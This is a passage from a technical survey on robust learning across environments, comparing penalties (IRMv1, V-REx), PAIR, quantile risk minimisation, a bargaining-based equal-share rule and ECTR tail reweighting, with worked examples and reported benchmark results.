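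The loss and the penalty often have opposing gradients, so a step that lowers one raises the other. The usual remedy is to minimise the loss plus λ times the penalty, but this can miss good compromises. Suppose three predictors have loss and penalty of (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0). None dominates another, but for any λ, one of the two extreme predictors has a lower weighted sum than the middle one. In the earlier threshold experiment, a small increase in λ similarly made the best threshold jump from the middle of the data to outside it.

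The other cause is a penalty that is too weak. In the simplified Coloured MNIST of Kamath and colleagues, another predictor also has zero IRMv1 penalty but a lower average risk than the IRM predictor. The IRM predictor is therefore not on the frontier, and better optimisation cannot reach it. Chen and colleagues add the V-REx variance penalty as a third objective, which puts the IRM predictor back on the frontier because it has equal risks across environments. They prove that, in this family of problems, the two penalties together admit exactly the predictors that satisfy the original IRM constraint.

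The proof relies on the same equal-noise premise as REx, because the stable feature is equally reliable in every environment.

Their method, PAIR, first trains a network by ERM. It then recalculates the weights on the loss and the two penalties at every step, to move towards a point where all three are equal once each is multiplied by a chosen preference number. In most experiments these numbers were 1 for the loss, 10¹⁰ for the IRMv1 penalty and 10¹² for the variance. At such a point, a loss of 0.5 would mean an IRMv1 penalty of 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so the target is almost exact invariance. The user still has to choose the preference numbers, but Chen and colleagues found that the results were not very sensitive to them.

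On the version of Coloured MNIST where IRMv1 should fail, PAIR reached a test accuracy of 83.7%, compared with 76.8% for IRMv1, 82.9% for V-REx and 81.6% for a fixed weighting of all three objectives. Most of the gain over IRMv1 therefore comes from the variance penalty.

Chen and colleagues also tested PAIR on six datasets from WILDS, a collection with realistic shifts, such as those between hospitals or countries. PAIR had the best average rank of nine methods. Compared with ERM, it raised worst-group accuracy on toxic comments from 56.0% to 75.2% and worst-region accuracy on satellite images from 32.3% to 35.5%. It did worse than ERM on wildlife photographs and cell images, and on the other two datasets the differences were smaller than the spread between runs. On the comments, the fixed weighting reached 74.3%, so the adaptive weights added 0.9 percentage points.

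They also tried using both validation accuracy and the penalties to choose among trained models. For IRMv1 on Coloured MNIST, this raised accuracy in the reversed environment from 9.9% to 24.2% and lowered it by 5 and 8 points in the other two environments. The penalties contain some information that validation accuracy lacks, but 24.2% is still far worse than guessing between two labels.

### A limit that most environments meet

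Eastwood and colleagues' quantile method minimises the level t that the risk stays below with probability α. A user who sets α = 0.9 accepts that one environment in ten may have a risk above t. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the numbers of environments and of examples in each grow. The result holds for any kind of shift, provided the environments are all independent draws from one population.

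The main test used photographs from wildlife cameras, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The table shows how risk was distributed across the test cameras.

| Training | Mean | Median | 90th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| Worst-case training | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
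| Quantile, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Worst-case training did worse than ERM even on the worst test camera, while the quantile method with high α improved both the average and the tail. Among the values of α that Eastwood and colleagues tried, 0.9 gave the lowest 90th-percentile risk and 0.99 the lowest 99th, as intended. This match did not hold for lower values of α, and α = 0.25 did worse than ERM even at the 25th percentile.

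If the test cameras come from the same population as the training cameras, ERM should have the best average performance, apart from chance and differences in how much data each camera supplied. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, or that the test cameras in WILDS are harder than the training ones. The second explanation would mean that the method helped here even though its main assumption was false.

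On a dataset of molecules, α = 0.99 lowered the highest risk in any environment from 16.04 to 7.16 and raised the average risk only from 0.051 to 0.053. However, the environments contain 3.6 molecules on average, so the highest risk may reflect a few unusual molecules.

Interpreting α literally requires many environments. With ten, the chance that at least one belongs to the worst 1% is about 10%, so the estimate at α = 0.99 depends mostly on the shape of the curve fitted to the ten risks. Fitting a curve can also move the predictor off the frontier. In the two-slope example, fitting a normal curve to the two risks and setting α = 0.9 gives b = 3.28, with risks of 6.2 and 9.1. The rule b = 3 has lower risks in both environments, 5 and 9, but they are further apart, so the fitted curve gives a higher estimate of the risk in other environments.

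An exact quantile has a more basic defect as a notion of fairness, because it ignores how large the risks above it are. At α = 0.9, it rates risks of 1 in nine environments and 100 in the tenth as better than a risk of 1.1 in all ten. CVaR, which averages the worst part of the distribution, gives the opposite ranking.

### An equal share of the possible gain

Han and colleagues compare environments by relative improvement:

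ρ_e(f) = ( R_e(f_0) − R_e(f) ) / ( R_e(f_0) − lowest risk in e )

The baseline f_0 usually predicts the average outcome, ignoring the inputs. The denominator is the most that any predictor in the class could gain over f_0 in environment e, and ρ_e is the share of that gain that f achieves. The rule is to maximise the smallest share across environments. Since ρ_e equals 1 minus the ratio of regret to possible gain, this is equivalent to minimising the worst regret after dividing each environment's regret by its possible gain.

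In the two-slope example, the baseline predicts zero and the possible gains are 1 and 9. A predictor with slope b achieves a share 1 − (b − 1)² of the first gain and 1 − (b − 3)²/9 of the second. These shares are equal at b = 1.5, where each environment gets 75% of its possible gain.

| Rule | b | Share in environment 1 | Share in environment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest worst negative reward | 1 | 100% | 56% |
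| Largest product of the gains | 1.27 | 93% | 67% |
| Largest smallest share | 1.5 | 75% | 75% |
| Smallest worst regret | 2 | 0% | 89% |
| Smallest worst risk | 3 | −300% | 100% |

Han and colleagues justify the rule by treating environments as parties to a negotiation. The baseline is what everyone gets if the talks fail. Each row of the table then corresponds to a known solution from bargaining theory. The product of the gains is John Nash's solution from 1950, and equal shares are the one that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975. For two parties, it is the only solution that satisfies four axioms:

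- Pareto optimality: no other predictor is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Symmetry: swapping the parties' names swaps their results and changes nothing else.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's risk by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, does not change the choice.
- Individual monotonicity: if a richer class of predictors leaves one party's best possible result unchanged, the other party does not end up worse off.

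Minimising the worst regret violates scale invariance, and Nash's solution violates monotonicity. With three or more parties, no rule satisfies all four axioms. In that case, Han and colleagues weaken the monotonicity axiom and maximise the smallest share, breaking ties by the second smallest share, and so on.

Unlike minimising the worst regret, the rule also guarantees that the chosen predictor does no worse than the baseline in any environment, as long as the class of predictors includes the baseline. The baseline's share is zero in every environment, so maximising the smallest share cannot select a predictor with a negative share in any of them.

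The experiments predict the logarithm of income from American survey data for 2018. Each of the 400 cases combines one of 50 states, one of two ways of dividing workers (by sex, or into white and non-white) and one of four inputs. The two groups' possible gains were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of cases. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes as white workers'. Minimising the worst regret there gave non-white workers 82% of their possible gain and white workers −74%, so predictions for white workers were worse than the baseline. Maximising the smallest share gave both groups 57% of their possible gains.

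Using all four inputs together reduced the imbalance, but the possible gain for white workers in North Dakota was still about a third of that for non-white workers. These results show that the choice of rule matters with real data, but not that equal shares are fairer, because the rule equalises the shares by construction. All the groups were also in the training data, so the experiments did not measure OOD risk.

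The balance depends on the baseline. If an existing model with slope 4 were the baseline in the two-slope example, the possible gains would be 9 and 1, and equal shares would give b = 2.5 instead of 1.5. Han and colleagues accept this and argue that a different baseline defines a different problem. They advise against using the ERM predictor as the baseline, because it is already a compromise between the groups.

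Scale invariance is also not obviously desirable. If an error in one hospital is ten times as harmful as in another, multiplying that hospital's risk by ten to reflect this does not change the choice. The axiom suits cases where the units of risk are not comparable, but it discards information when they are.

Perhaps the most serious difficulty is an environment with almost nothing to gain. If the slope in environment 1 is 0.1 instead of 1, its possible gain is only 0.01. Equal shares then give b = 0.19, and both environments get about 12% of their possible gain. Environment 2 loses almost eight of its nine possible units, while environment 1 gains about a thousandth of a unit. Any b above 0.2 would make environment 1 worse than the baseline, so the no-harm guarantee rules it out, however much environment 2 would gain. Such environments also need the most data, because the error bound that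 Han and colleagues prove is inversely proportional to the smallest possible gain.

### Hard cases within an environment

An environment's risk is an average over its examples, so a rule that balances environments can still neglect a minority inside one of them. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ECTR, which gives every environment the same fixed weight but gives hard examples more weight within each environment. A second network learns the example weights and is trained to maximize the objective that the predictor is trained to minimize.

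Another term limits how far the weights can concentrate. With the losses fixed and no invariance penalty, the best weights for the second network are proportional to exp(ℓ_i/τ), where ℓ_i is the loss on example i and τ is the strength of the limit. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 2.1. The hard example gets 45% of the weight at τ = 1 and 12% at τ = 10, compared with 10% under equal weights.

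ECTR's invariance penalty resembles IRMv1's but uses the gradient's absolute value. ECTR computes the penalty from the same weighted examples as the loss, because otherwise the many easy examples could hide a failure on the few that contradict a shortcut. In simulations with a reversed spurious correlation and noisier test inputs, weighting both the penalty and the loss, rather than the loss alone, raised worst-group accuracy from 60.5% to 68.4% in the hardest setting and from 70.3% to 73.6% in the easiest.

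The results on real data are less clear. On house prices with known environments, the worst error was 0.546, compared with 0.594 for the closest earlier method, but this difference is smaller than the spread over three runs, which was 0.06 to 0.08. On celebrity photographs and census incomes, worst-group accuracy improved by 0.8 and 0.2 points, also within the spread.

An example can also have high loss because its label is wrong. Wang and colleagues corrupted 10% of the photograph labels. A simple rule that trains on the examples with the highest loss gave the corrupted ones about twice their proportional weight, while ECTR's weighting was almost exactly proportional. When 40% of the house prices were corrupted, however, ECTR had a slightly higher worst error than the same method with equal weights.

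ECTR weights all environments equally, so the balance between them is fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues tried weighting environments by size or by risk instead, and accuracy in their simulations changed by about 0.1 points at most. In the two-slope example, however, the weights determine the whole result.

### Drawing the boundaries

All these rules take the list of environments as given. If a hospital starts to report its two wards separately, equal weighting and a quantile over environments both count it twice. The worst risk, the worst regret and the smallest share stay the same if the wards are alike. A quantile over hospitals also differs from a quantile over patients, since the tenth of hospitals above the limit may treat half of all patients if they are the largest.

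Merging environments can completely hide a conflict between them. If the two environments in the two-slope example are pooled in equal parts, every rule based only on the pooled risk selects b = 2. The pooled environment then achieves 100% of its possible gain and has zero regret, but predictions for people from environment 1 are no better than always predicting zero.
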